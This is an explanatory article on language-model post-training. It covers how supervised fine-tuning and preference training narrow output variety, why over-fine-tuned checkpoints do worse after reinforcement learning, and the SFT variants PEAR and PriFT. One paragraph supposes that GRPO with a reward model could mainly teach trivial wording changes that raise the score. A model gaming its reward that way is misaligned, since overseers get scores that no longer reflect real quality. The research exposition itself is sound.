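A judge that reads two stories at a time can't detect that an assistant keeps writing the same one. Preference training helps someone who wants one bedtime story, but it might not help a teacher who wants a different story for each of 16 pupils.

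The RL-Zero models kept about all of the base model's variety in stories, but they had received no reward for writing and wrote no better than the base model, winning only about half of their comparisons with it. Their 93% average therefore doesn't show that reinforcement learning can produce a good assistant without narrowing it. On Alpaca, a set of everyday requests, the RL-Zero model with mixed rewards won 77% of comparisons with the base model but lost about half of the base model's variety. The versions rewarded for code and for following instructions lost nearly as much variety there without a similar gain in quality.

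### Whether the data or the method is responsible

Karouzos and colleagues argue that where variety disappears depends more on the training data than on the method. Both lines used the same methods in the same order, but the Think model's demonstrations came from only two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, while the Instruct model's came from a wider range, including several GPT models. On their account, a model that imitates two similar teachers well will give a narrow range of answers, which leaves little variety for DPO to remove. They advise developers who value variety to collect demonstrations from more teachers.

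To test whether reasoning caused the loss of variety, they made the Think models answer without it. They report that this never restored variety, but in their own results the variety of the finished Think model's answers roughly doubled on all three summarisation tasks. The summaries also got worse, so the added variety was of little use. On the other 12 tasks, variety rose only slightly or fell, which supports their conclusion.

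A more serious problem is that the Instruct line did not start from the base model. Its developers took the Think model after SFT and fine-tuned it again. The 38% loss in the table is therefore the net result of a 62% loss and a partial recovery during the second round of SFT, which used broader data. This supports the view that SFT need not always narrow a model, but the new data also left out the reasoning and added other kinds of task, and any of these changes could have increased variety. Testing the argument would require a model that went straight from the base model to SFT on the broader data, and none of the 13 models did.

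The two lines also finished with nearly the same variety, 38% and 34%. Karouzos and colleagues accept that the data had more effect on when and how abruptly variety disappeared than on how much was left. The preference data differed too, with the Instruct line's including longer conversations and pairs judged by GPT models. All the models belong to one family and share one base model, so other developers' models might behave differently.

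The averages also obscure a pattern that matters for chat. These are the Instruct line's losses on six of the tasks, again as a share of the base model's variety.

| Task | Lost by the end of SFT | Lost in DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests (Alpaca) | 47% | 15% |
| Stories (WritingPrompts) | 49% | 9% |
| Contested topics (PRISM) | 65% | 11% |
| Difficult requests from real users (WildBench) | 61% | 2% |
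| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | 20% | 53% |
| Algebra | 10% | 42% |

DPO removed the most variety in summaries and algebra. For the four tasks closest to ordinary assistant use, SFT accounted for most of the loss, even in the Instruct line.

### The case against the preference stage

Earlier research mostly attributed the loss of variety to preference training. *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning* (2026) summarises the literature as finding that reinforcement learning from preferences consistently reduces variety compared with SFT. The best-known evidence comes from *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* by Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023). They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For each of 500 posts,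 they sampled 16 summaries from each version.

After RLHF, the summaries of a given post were much less varied in wording and meaning. A third measure, which uses a classifier to check whether answers imply or contradict each other, showed no meaningful difference. Kirk and colleagues also found a smaller drop in variety across summaries of different posts, which suggests that RLHF pushed the model somewhat towards one style whatever the post was about.

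These results conflict less with the Olmo 3 study than they seem to. Kirk and colleagues mainly compared SFT with RLHF, so their comparison can't show how much variety SFT had already removed from the base model. They also concentrated on summaries, where Olmo 3's Instruct line lost a lot of variety in DPO as well. In initial tests on general instructions, they saw no meaningful difference in variety between SFT and RLHF. They suspected that their measures worked poorly on long answers, but the result also fits the small losses from DPO on open-ended requests in the table above.

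*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) reports that RLHF reduced variety in most settings on MT-Bench, a test of conversation. Some of its starting models were already finished assistants, so these results also do not show how much variety SFT had removed earlier.

There is good theoretical reason to expect preference training to narrow answers. Under Pan and colleagues' formula, DPO with β at 0.1 can turn a 60% preference into a 98% share of the model's answers, whereas the SFT target would be 60%. On a contested question, the minority view would rarely appear. But SFT can also remove variety, because its data often contain only one answer to each prompt, and a model that copies that answer perfectly will give no other.

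Kirk and colleagues found that a stronger KL penalty reduced both the quality and the variety of the summaries. The drop in quality was expected, but a stronger penalty should keep the policy closer to the SFT model and so preserve more variety. They did not establish why variety fell.

### Asking for the other view

An assistant with a narrow default might still serve people who disagree with it, if it can answer differently when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether training also damages this ability. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions in which two cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, lead to different but reasonable choices. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 to favour one of the two values.

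Early in the first pass of SFT, the models already chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those on topics left out of training. As training went on, they also became worse at following an explicit instruction to answer according to the opposite value. When the models answered in their own words, this decline came later. Dierking and colleagues found similar effects in the models they trained with DPO and RLHF.

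Most of the failures occurred because the models could no longer identify which of the two answers matched the value described, not because they refused to follow the instruction. Further fine-tuning on just that recognition task restored much of their ability to switch sides and mostly preserved their default view. The earlier training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment can't show how much of this ability ordinary assistants lose.

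### Keeping variety during SFT

*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) attributes much of the narrowing to the usual SFT loss. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and the demonstration uses the one with 20%. The loss pushes that token's score up by 0.8 and the others down by 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. As in the boiling water example, it lowers the scores of good alternatives along with bad ones. With enough repetition, the demonstration's token ends up with nearly all the probability.

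Their alternative, GEM, takes probability mainly from the tokens that the model already favours. In its simplest form, it lowers only the most likely token, and it stops once the demonstration's token has become the most likely. The version they used for training is less abrupt. Its ideal result is

π(y) ∝ p(y)^β

where p is the distribution of answers in the data and β is between 0 and 1. With β at 0.7, as in their experiments, a choice that is split 80 to 20 in the data becomes about 73 to 27 in the model.

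Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on answers from UltraFeedback, using either GEM or ordinary SFT. When the model answered once, its win rates in chat were similar, at 24.9% with GEM and 24.5% with ordinary SFT. When a reward model chose the best of 32 answers, GEM was 3.1 points ahead. In programming, the model solved 82.5% of problems at least once in 100 attempts with GEM and 75.5% with ordinary SFT. GEM also caused less forgetting, with scores on six general tests falling by an average of 0.3 points, compared with 1.5 for ordinary SFT.

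Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026) argue in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* that SFT also neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data. Their method, TOFU, therefore combines GEM with extra weight on tokens that the model still predicts poorly. The table shows their results for short stories written by the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 after fine-tuning on the Alpaca dataset. A language model judged the quality of the stories.

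| Training | Overlap in wording (Self-BLEU, lower is more varied) | Quality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.3 | 3.7 |
| Ordinary SFT | 24.5 | 4.8 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 |

Ordinary SFT reduced variety in all six models tested, except for Qwen3 on short stories. Qwen3 had already been through post-training and kept starting to reason before it wrote. TOFU also did best on NoveltyBench, which uses a classifier to judge whether answers differ in meaning, so its advantage extended beyond wording. Variety is easy to increase if quality is allowed to drop. For example, another method cut OLMo 2's overlap to 3.9, but the quality of its stories fell to 3.0.

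In mathematics, the extra variety could make individual attempts less accurate. A Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters solved 88.0% of school maths problems at least once after training with TOFU, compared with 81.7% after ordinary SFT, but its average attempt succeeded only 46.8% of the time, down from 60.1%. That trade-off is reasonable for a developer who can check many attempts and keep a correct one, but bad for a user who sees a single answer. Klypa and Cherednichenko did not train their models with reinforcement learning afterwards, so the variety they preserved might not remain in a finished assistant.

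## Whether a better fine-tuned model gives a better final model

An SFT run produces several saved versions of the model, and the developer chooses one as the starting point for reinforcement learning. Developers often choose the version with the highest test score. They expect reinforcement learning to add to that score, so that the best SFT model also becomes the best final model. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) note in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that companies often give the two stages to separate teams, each working on its own scores.

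This reasoning holds only if reinforcement learning adds about the same amount to every model. Suppose one SFT model scores 40% and another 35%. If reinforcement learning adds 5 points to the stronger model and 15 to the weaker one, the weaker one finishes ahead, 50% to 45%.

SFT doesn't always raise a model's test scores. In *PriFT*, Wang, Salzmann and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 on 100,000 worked solutions to maths problems. Its average on five maths tests fell from 29.9% to 23.2%. A Qwen2.5 model specialised in mathematics improved, but only from 21.0% to 23.5%.

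### Scores before and after reinforcement learning

Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters, using more than a million GPU hours. They started from a Llama 3 model and a Mistral model that were already finished assistants, and from a Qwen3 base model. They fine-tuned each on worked maths solutions, then trained it with GRPO on problems with checkable answers. In some experiments they varied the number of examples and of passes through them. In others they kept the training settings the same and fine-tuned on the shortest solutions, the longest, or a random selection. They scored each model by its average pass@1 on seven maths tests.

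Llama and Mistral models that scored higher after SFT usually had higher final scores too. The rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.69 and 0.78, where 1 means the orderings match exactly and 0 means they are unrelated. The SFT score therefore helps predict the final result, but a developer who relied on it would often pick the wrong model.

Repeating examples was one reason the SFT score led to wrong picks. Eight passes through the same examples gave a better SFT score than two but a visibly worse result after reinforcement learning. But in most experiments, two passes through half the examples beat one pass through all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

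SFT scores were also misleading for models trained on short solutions. Their scores rose quickly because the solutions resembled what the models already wrote, but models trained on a random selection did better in the end.

The results for Qwen3 contradict the usual reasoning most directly. Repeated SFT on the same data raised the model's score well above the base model's, but after reinforcement learning it did worse than a base model trained with reinforcement learning alone. Most of the training sets chosen by length had the same effect. But SFT on the longest solutions, or on a mixture of the 10,000 longest and 10,000 shortest, gave a better final result than skipping SFT. Whether SFT harmed the final model therefore depended on the examples and how often they were repeated.

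### Why too much SFT leaves little to learn from

*When RL Fails after SFT* compares three versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, each fine-tuned on 100,000 maths examples for a different length of time. The researchers chose this model because its pre-training text did not include the test problems. The table gives results on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Version | Entropy | Pass@1 after SFT | Further gain from repeated attempts | Pass@1 after reinforcement learning |
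|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-trained | 0.281 | 9.7% | 13.7 points | not given |
| Moderately trained (2 passes) | 0.184 | 15.2% | 15.3 points | 25.7% |
| Over-trained (32 passes) | 0.024 | 15.8% | 11.2 points | 22.0% |

The over-trained model was slightly ahead before preference training and 3.7 points behind after it. The paper's tables give no final score for the under-trained model, so we can't confirm from them that too little SFT also leads to a worse result.

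If every token in a 100-token solution were a choice between two options, an entropy of 0.184 (in natural logarithms) would mean that the less likely option had a probability of about 4.5%, and an entropy of 0.024 would mean about 0.4%. The moderately trained model would then write its most likely solution word for word about 1% of the time, and the over-trained model would do so about 70% of the time. Real text has many near-certain tokens and a few uncertain ones, so the true difference is probably less extreme, but the over-trained model's samples will still be much more alike than the moderately trained model's.

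Identical samples are useless to GRPO, which learns only from differences within a group. Imagine two models that both get 25% of their answers right on 100 maths problems:

- **The varied model** has a 25% chance of success on every problem, and its attempts differ. In a group of eight samples, the chance of having both right and wrong answers is 1 − 0.75⁸ − 0.25⁸, or about 90%.
- **The rigid model** always writes the same solution to a given problem. It is right on 25 problems and wrong on 75. Every group contains eight copies of one answer, so the eight rewards are all 1 or all 0.

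The rigid model therefore learns nothing from the 100 problems, while the varied model can learn from about 90 of them, even though both have the same pass@1.

A real over-trained model is less rigid than this, and the one in the experiment did improve. But in reinforcement learning its parameters moved less than the moderately trained model's, even though its gradients, which set the direction and size of each update, were larger. The researchers call this a loss of plasticity, meaning the model has become harder to change.

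They tested this by partly undoing the SFT. They averaged the over-trained model's parameters with the base model's, then reset the small share of neurons that contributed most to its overconfident predictions. This cut the model's average score on mathematics and general-knowledge tests from 10.0% to 5.4%, which was also below the moderately trained model's score. After reinforcement learning, the treated model scored 17.5%, slightly above the moderately trained model's 17.0% and further above the untreated over-trained model's 14.9%.

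The over-training in this experiment was deliberately extreme. The researchers used twice as many passes as InstructGPT's 16 and left out the usual gradual reduction in learning rate. However, Kang and colleagues cite Meta's 2025 report on its Llama 4 models for the view that too much SFT may constrain later reinforcement learning. One developer's experience is weaker evidence than a comparison of matched runs, but it suggests that a similar problem isn't limited to small research models.

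### Better predictors than the SFT score

Since reinforcement learning needs varied attempts, a developer could measure how many problems the SFT model solves at least once in many tries. In the example above, pass@8 is about 90% for the varied model and 25% for the rigid one. Kang and colleagues propose measuring pass@64 and the loss on held-out solutions. The table shows how well each measure predicted the order of the final scores.

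| Measure after SFT | Llama, varying amount and passes | Mistral, varying amount and passes | Llama, varying the examples | Mistral, varying the examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 | | |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

The result for held-out loss is surprising, because this loss can rise while an SFT model's answers improve, as it did for InstructGPT and LIMA. But overconfidence also raises the loss, and an overconfident model produces little variety in its answers for reinforcement learning to learn from. A rise in held-out loss could therefore be a sign of worse results after reinforcement learning, even if the SFT model's own answers are no worse.

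Held-out loss works only for comparing models trained on the same kind of data. A model trained on short solutions will predict other short solutions well, regardless of how well it would do after reinforcement learning. Pass@64 doesn't have this limitation, but it takes a lot of compute to estimate. Kang and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each problem. That could still be a small amount of compute compared with days of reinforcement learning.

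### Rank inversion in programming

Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, found a case where following the usual rule meant choosing the worst starting point. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 programming model on 5,000 problems, saved it at five points, and trained each version with the same reinforcement learning. They repeated everything three times and tested the models on 40 programming problems.

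| Passes of SFT | Entropy after SFT | Pass@1 after SFT | Best pass@10 during reinforcement learning | Pass@10 in a fuller test afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 55.3% |

The version with the best pass@1 after SFT did worst after reinforcement learning on both measures. The gap between the least and most fine-tuned versions was 32.5 points when measured during training, using 20 samples per problem and the best result from each run. It was only 4.4 points when measured after training with 128 samples per problem, where the version fine-tuned for 1.9 passes did best.

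Reinforcement learning also lowered pass@10 for all five versions in the fuller test. The version with 5.8 passes had scored 70.0% before reinforcement learning. These runs are therefore better evidence about how SFT affects the loss of variety than about how much reinforcement learning can add.

Aphale and Liu explain the inversion with the probability that all g samples in a group receive the same reward. If each sample has a chance p of being correct, this is

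(1 − p)^g + p^g

With eight samples per group, more than half the groups are useless once p falls below 8.3%. For the most fine-tuned model, p began at 18.7% but had dropped to 2.0% by step 200 of 400. At 2.0%, the formula gives 85% useless groups. The real share was probably higher, because the formula treats all problems as equally hard. If some are easy and others nearly impossible, more groups will be all correct or all wrong.

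The formula explains why a model that has fallen this far doesn't recover, but not why it fell, since a group with equal rewards shouldn't push it in any direction. Aphale and Liu suggest that weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step, and leftover momentum in the optimiser gradually reduced its ability. They did not test this separately.

Four versions of a DeepSeek programming model with 6.7 billion parameters showed no inversion, ranking in the same order by pass@10 before and after reinforcement learning. Their pass@1 after SFT was between 35% and 41%, far above the 8.3% threshold, and their pass@10 after reinforcement learning was between 84% and 88%. Overtraining may therefore do the most harm when the problems are hard for the model to begin with.

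For the Qwen model, pass@64 was a weaker predictor than in Kang and colleagues' experiments. It ranged only from 89.7% to 93.2% across the five versions, so it barely distinguished them. Entropy was more useful. Its correlation with the best pass@10 during reinforcement learning was 0.69, compared with −0.75 for pass@1.

Entropy can also be misleading, because spreading probability over random tokens raises it without giving a model other ways to solve a problem. In one run, Aphale and Liu raised entropy with label smoothing, which trains a model to keep a little probability on every token in its vocabulary. This version had by far the best pass@1 after SFT, at 60.0%, but its pass@10 during reinforcement learning never exceeded 21.4%.

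### Hard problems and other people's solutions

If a model never solves a problem, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward, so fine-tuning on a correct solution seems the natural remedy. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried this in *POPE* with 256 maths problems that a finished 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 assistant had failed in all 128 attempts.

Reinforcement learning alone eventually raised pass@1 on these problems to 13.6%. With SFT on complete solutions from people or other sources, pass@1 was 2.0%, and the model's score on the 2025 AIME competition fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. The paper doesn't make clear whether these SFT scores come from before or after reinforcement learning. It reports separately that reinforcement learning after SFT solved almost no more of the hard problems than reinforcement learning alone.

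Qu and colleagues describe a dilemma in choosing how long to fine-tune. After many passes over the solutions, the model memorises them and its entropy becomes too low for it to explore. After only a few, its entropy is high, but it can't reliably write in its own style or in that of the solutions.

The solutions helped when the researchers put them in the prompt instead. In their method, POPE, the model sees the opening of a solution and finishes it, and it is trained only on its own continuation. Half the training prompts include an opening, and the other half give only the problem. On the hard problems, with no opening provided, pass@1 rose to 15.5% and pass@16 rose to 42.5%, compared with a pass@16 of 32.9% for reinforcement learning alone. The model had learned to continue from a good opening, and it could sometimes reach a similar point by itself.

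Other experiments found large benefits from SFT on a stronger model's answers. In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 base models on about 100,000 correct solutions to logic puzzles, generated by the finished 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They then ran reinforcement learning on a different collection of puzzles and tested the models on held-out puzzles from that collection.

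| Base model | Reinforcement learning alone | SFT, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 2.8% | 13.1% |
| 4 billion parameters | 8.0% | 49.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | 15.0% | 53.3% |

These gains are large enough to show that SFT helped later training and did more than change the models' style. The base models probably solved too few puzzles for reinforcement learning to make much progress, and SFT gave them methods that reinforcement learning could then improve. SFT made a large difference within the same budget, though longer reinforcement learning might have narrowed the gap.

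Zhang and colleagues' results probably differ from Qu and colleagues' because both the starting models and the solutions were different. Qu and colleagues started with a finished assistant that had its own way of reasoning, and imitating solutions in a very different style could disrupt it. Zhang and colleagues' base models had no such training to lose, and they learned from a closely related model that already reasoned at length.

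### PEAR

Zhang and colleagues also compared 19 models fine-tuned with different versions of the SFT loss. One version, which excluded tokens that the model assigned low probability, gave the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model its best score before reinforcement learning and its worst score after it. Pass@k with a large k didn't always predict how the models ranked after reinforcement learning either. Kang and colleagues' predictors worked well when the data and the number of passes varied, but they may be less reliable when the loss itself changes.

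The researchers' method, PEAR, changes the loss to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Suppose a demonstration starts with a clever substitution and then needs twenty lines of algebra that the model would almost never write. Ordinary SFT makes the substitution more likely. During reinforcement learning, the model then makes the substitution, fails to complete the algebra and receives no reward. PEAR therefore gives a token less weight when the model is unlikely to continue as the demonstration does.

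For each token y_t in a demonstration, PEAR first compares the probability under the model in training, π, with that under the teacher, the model that wrote the demonstration:

d_t = π(y_t) / π_teacher(y_t)

It then gives each token a weight by multiplying the ratios of all the tokens that come after it:

G_t = γ^(T−t) × d_t₊₁ × d_t₊₂ × … × d_T

T is the length of the demonstration, and γ, set to 0.999, slightly reduces the weight of tokens far from the end. The loss is the usual one with these weights added:

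L = −Σ G_t × log π(y_t)

Training treats each weight as a fixed number when it computes an update, so the model can't lower its loss by manipulating the weights.

For example, the teacher might give the second and third tokens of a three-token demonstration probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, while the model in training gives them 0.3 and 0.4. The ratios of the model's probabilities to the teacher's are then 1/3 and 1/2. Without γ, the first token gets a weight of 1/6, the second 1/2 and the third 1. The first token gets the least weight because the model is unlikely to write both of the tokens that follow it.

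These weights come from importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution using samples from another. If the teacher writes a certain ending 80% of the time and the model in training writes it 20% of the time, each copy gets a weight of 0.25, so that ending counts as much as it would in the model's own text.

Multiplying hundreds of ratios can produce extremely large or small weights, so Zhang and colleagues limit each ratio to between about 0.92 and 1.35. A single unusual token then makes little difference, but 50 unlikely tokens in a row reduce the weight of the tokens before them to about 2%.

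A token's own probability doesn't affect its weight, so the model can still learn a step it would never have produced itself, as long as it can continue from there. This seems to improve the final model. When Zhang and colleagues instead weighted each token by its own ratio, the 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 18% on maths tests after reinforcement learning, compared with 23% after ordinary SFT and 26% after PEAR.

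On the logic puzzles, PEAR raised the same model's final score from 13.1% to 38.3%, and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 49.5% to 59.8%. In mathematics, average pass@1 after reinforcement learning rose by four to six points for three of the four models in the main comparison. Before reinforcement learning, PEAR did not always score higher than ordinary SFT, so a developer who looked only at SFT scores might have rejected it.

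The fourth model improved far more, from 14% to 39%. It had already learned to reason by training on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and ordinary SFT may have damaged that ability. The comparison doesn't include reinforcement learning without new SFT, so PEAR's advantage here could come largely from damaging that ability less.

PEAR needs the teacher's probability for every token, which companies that sell access to a model may not provide. Zhang and colleagues found that using probabilities from a similar open model instead still gave much better results than ordinary SFT on the logic puzzles.

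### PriFT

Wang and colleagues' method, PriFT, weights each token by how plausible it was to the model before SFT. In the simpler version, PriFT-prob, the weight is the probability the pre-SFT model gave the token, so a token with a probability of 60% gets a weight of 0.6 and one with 2% gets 0.02.

DFT multiplies each token's loss by the probability the model currently gives that token. Wang and colleagues found that this creates a feedback loop. Tokens that start with a high probability get large weights, which raises their probability and so their weights, while tokens that start with a low probability get little training and fall further behind. PriFT breaks the loop by using the same formula with probabilities from a frozen copy of the original model.

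The second version, PriFT-mass, keeps a demonstration's token only if the probabilities of all tokens that were no more likely than it add up to at least 50%. Suppose the original model gave three possible tokens 50%, 30% and 20%. Their totals are 100%, 50% and 20%, so PriFT-mass would train on either of the first two but not the last. This avoids favouring trivial tokens, such as the second half of a common phrase, just because the model gave them a probability near 100%.

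The table shows average results in mathematics for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, before and after reinforcement learning with DAPO, a variant of GRPO.

| SFT method | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Pass@16 before | Pass@16 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 23.2% | 42.7% | 55.0% | 70.2% |
| DFT | 36.4% | 39.6% | 57.4% | 59.4% |
| PriFT-prob | 36.7% | 46.2% | 63.8% | 70.2% |
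| PriFT-mass | 39.2% | 47.7% | 65.6% | 67.6% |

DFT was 13.2 points ahead of ordinary SFT before reinforcement learning and 3.1 points behind after it. A developer could not have predicted this reversal from pass@16, because DFT was slightly ahead on that too. In a related model, Wang and colleagues found that DFT had left many tokens with almost no entropy, which again suggests that too little variety remained. But the two PriFT versions had the highest pass@1 both before and after reinforcement learning, so a model that scores well after SFT can also score well at the end.

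PEAR and PriFT both give less weight to text that doesn't suit the model, but they can weight individual tokens differently. If the clever substitution had a probability of 2% and the model could easily do the algebra that follows, PriFT-prob would give the substitution almost no weight, while PEAR would give it a high weight. PEAR should therefore be better at teaching unfamiliar first steps. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that PriFT-prob can hinder learning in specialised subjects, where important words may start with a low probability.

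PriFT is simpler to use than PEAR because it needs no information about the teacher and a developer can calculate all the weights once before training. This adds about 17% to the computation for two passes of SFT. PEAR's weights change with the model, so they could create a loop like DFT's, but PEAR's good pass@8 results after reinforcement learning suggest that this wasn't a serious problem. The two papers used different data and reinforcement-learning settings, so we can't tell from their scores which method is better.

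### Tests closer to conversation

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, logic puzzles and programming, where a program can check the answer. Zhang and colleagues also tested PEAR on following instructions, using a Qwen3 base model with 0.6 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning, the model scored 57.7% on IF-Eval with PEAR and 37.3% with ordinary SFT. IF-Eval uses requests that a user might make, such as keeping to a word limit, but software can check these too. Zhang and colleagues leave reward models trained on human preferences to future work.

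*When RL Fails after SFT* includes a multi-turn test in which an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model acts as a customer-service agent and another language model plays the customer. After reinforcement learning on retail tasks, the moderately fine-tuned version completed 78.3% of retail tasks and the over-trained version 70.3%. The over-trained version completed more airline tasks, 19.9% against 16.1%, although the paper's text describes it as worse on both. Over-training therefore seems to have hurt performance on retail tasks, which the model had practised, but the results for conversation as a whole are mixed.

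The earlier studies of DPO give mixed evidence from ordinary chat data. Chatterjee and colleagues' best SFT models were still the best after DPO, but Ren and Sutherland's model trained on both preferred and rejected answers was slightly worse than the comparison model before DPO and clearly better afterward.

After too much SFT, reinforcement learning might also fail differently with a reward model than with a program that checks answers. A program gives eight near-identical maths solutions the same reward, so learning stops. A reward model could give eight near-identical refund emails scores that differ by a hundredth of a point. Standard GRPO divides by the spread of the scores within the group, which would turn these differences into full-sized updates. Training would continue, but it might mostly teach the model to make trivial wording changes that raise its score.

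## Whether conversation training is still a separate stage

Most experiments on SFT follow the order OpenAI used for InstructGPT. Researchers take a base model trained mainly on ordinary text, fine-tune it once, and then train it on preferences or rewards. But many developers now put instructions and dialogue into the later part of pre-training, fine-tune several times, and sometimes run SFT after reinforcement learning as well as before it.

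### Conversation-like text before SFT

Many developers now add a phase called mid-training between general pre-training and SFT. It is next-token training on selected data such as mathematics, code and instructions, usually mixed with some ordinary text. For Olmo 3, mid-training used 100 billion tokens, about twice as many as the SFT set for Olmo 3 Think. Ettinger and colleagues included instructions and worked reasoning in this data to prepare the model for later stages.

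The company Reflection AI used far more for Beam, a 501-billion-parameter model released in October 2026. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 950 billion tokens of mid-training, after 23.8 trillion of pre-training. The developers used other language models to rewrite technical passages as tutorials and multi-turn discussions. They also took forum questions about using a computer's command line, rewrote each one to make sense on its own, and had a model write a new answer. A long thread about recovering a deleted file might become a clear question followed by a correct answer, which is very close to a demonstration.

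Developers often call a model a "base model" even after it has been through mid-training. Olmo 3's base model had been through mid-training, so the RL-Zero models had already trained on instructions and worked reasoning even though they skipped SFT. Karouzos and colleagues measured the loss of variety relative to the same base model, so their figures exclude any lost in mid-training.

*From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture from December, treats mid-training and SFT as one step between pre-training and reinforcement learning. Lambert writes that it is unclear whether a "true base model" still exists, publicly or inside the companies. Lambert uses the term for a model with very little step-by-step reasoning ability, not one that has never trained on conversations. The remark is also an expert's impression rather than a measurement.

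Even with mid-training, Beam's developers used a short round of SFT to teach the chat format, the syntax for calling software tools, and some habits of reasoning.

### How mid-training affects SFT

Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, tested mid-training in a controlled experiment. They trained models with 70 million to 1 billion parameters from scratch, each on 128 billion tokens. They trained the control models only on ordinary web text. For the others, from some point in training onwards, they replaced 5% to 20% of the web text with one of five kinds of data: code; mathematics; FLAN's academic tasks; general knowledge and dialogue; or better-filtered web pages.

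They then fine-tuned the models on each of four datasets and measured the loss on held-out examples. The table shows this loss (lower is better) for the largest models after four kinds of mid-training.

| SFT data | Web text only | Code | Mathematics | FLAN | Knowledge and dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 2.174 | 1.888 | 2.175 | 2.174 | 2.174 |
| School maths | 0.942 | 0.927 | 0.851 | 0.942 | 0.943 |
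| Science questions | 1.858 | 1.873 | 1.876 | 1.856 | 1.856 |
| LIMA's conversations | 3.316 | 3.315 | 3.310 | 3.316 | 3.315 |

Mid-training helped most when its data resembled the SFT data. To measure the resemblance, Liu and colleagues compared how often each token appears in two datasets. They then calculated

advantage = similarity(mid-training data, SFT data) − similarity(web text, SFT data)

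For the smallest models, this advantage had a correlation of 0.869 with the improvement after SFT. The relationship was weaker in larger models.

Models that gained more on the SFT data also tended to forget less of their pre-training, with a correlation of 0.64. After SFT on school maths, for example, the largest model's loss on web text was 3.018 if it had already trained on mathematics and 3.134 if it had not. Liu and colleagues offer a partial explanation by deriving an upper limit on how much SFT can raise the loss on pre-training text:

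increase ≤ −η × Σ (g_pre · g_SFT) + η × c × (L_start − L_best)

Here η is the size of each update, and g_pre and g_SFT are the gradients of the two losses. The formula multiplies these gradients and adds up the results over all updates. L_start is the initial SFT loss, L_best is the lowest possible SFT loss, and c depends on how sharply the pre-training loss curves. The first term is favourable when updates that improve the model on the SFT data also improve it on web text. The second is smaller when the model starts with a low SFT loss, because the model then has less to learn. A smaller limit doesn't guarantee less forgetting, but it fits the pattern they found.

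Mixing also worked better than switching entirely to specialised data. For models with 160 million parameters, the loss on Python code was 2.314 with no mid-training, 2.219 after a late switch to pure code, and 2.134 with 20% code from early on. The mixture used only about half as much code in total as the late switch, but it started much earlier, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of mixing from that of timing. In further runs, a mixture with 80% code gave the best results when it started early and did harm when it started late.

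The results for conversation are much less encouraging. None of the mixtures made much difference to the largest model's loss on LIMA's data. The mixture with dialogue lowered loss on this data from 3.828 to 3.736 for the models with 160 million parameters, but raised it slightly for those with 410 million.

This is weak evidence against putting conversations into mid-training. FLAN's academic tasks made up only 5% of Liu and colleagues' mixture. The LIMA loss counted the prompts as well as the answers, and held-out loss is a poor guide to the quality of an assistant's answers. Liu and colleagues have good evidence that mid-training prepares small models for code and mathematics, but they did not test whether it improves conversation.

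### SFT in several rounds

Developers also differ in how often they use SFT and what they do afterwards. For Llama 3, Meta repeated SFT and DPO over six rounds, according to Lambert and Timbers's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026). In each round, the model wrote several answers to every prompt, a reward model picked the best, and Meta used these for SFT. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a newer pattern in which developers train several specialist models and then combine them.

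| Model | Training after general pre-training | Source of the SFT answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (2024) | Six rounds of sampling, filtering, SFT and DPO | Llama 3 models from the process itself |
| Olmo 3 Think (2025) | Mid-training, long documents, SFT, DPO, verifiable-reward RL | Largely other language models |
| MiMo-V2-Flash (2026) | SFT, separate RL for each specialist, then distillation into one model | Xiaomi's own specialist models |
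| Beam (2026) | Mid-training, short SFT and RL for each of two experts, then distillation into one model | An earlier version of Beam, for the expert in agent tasks |

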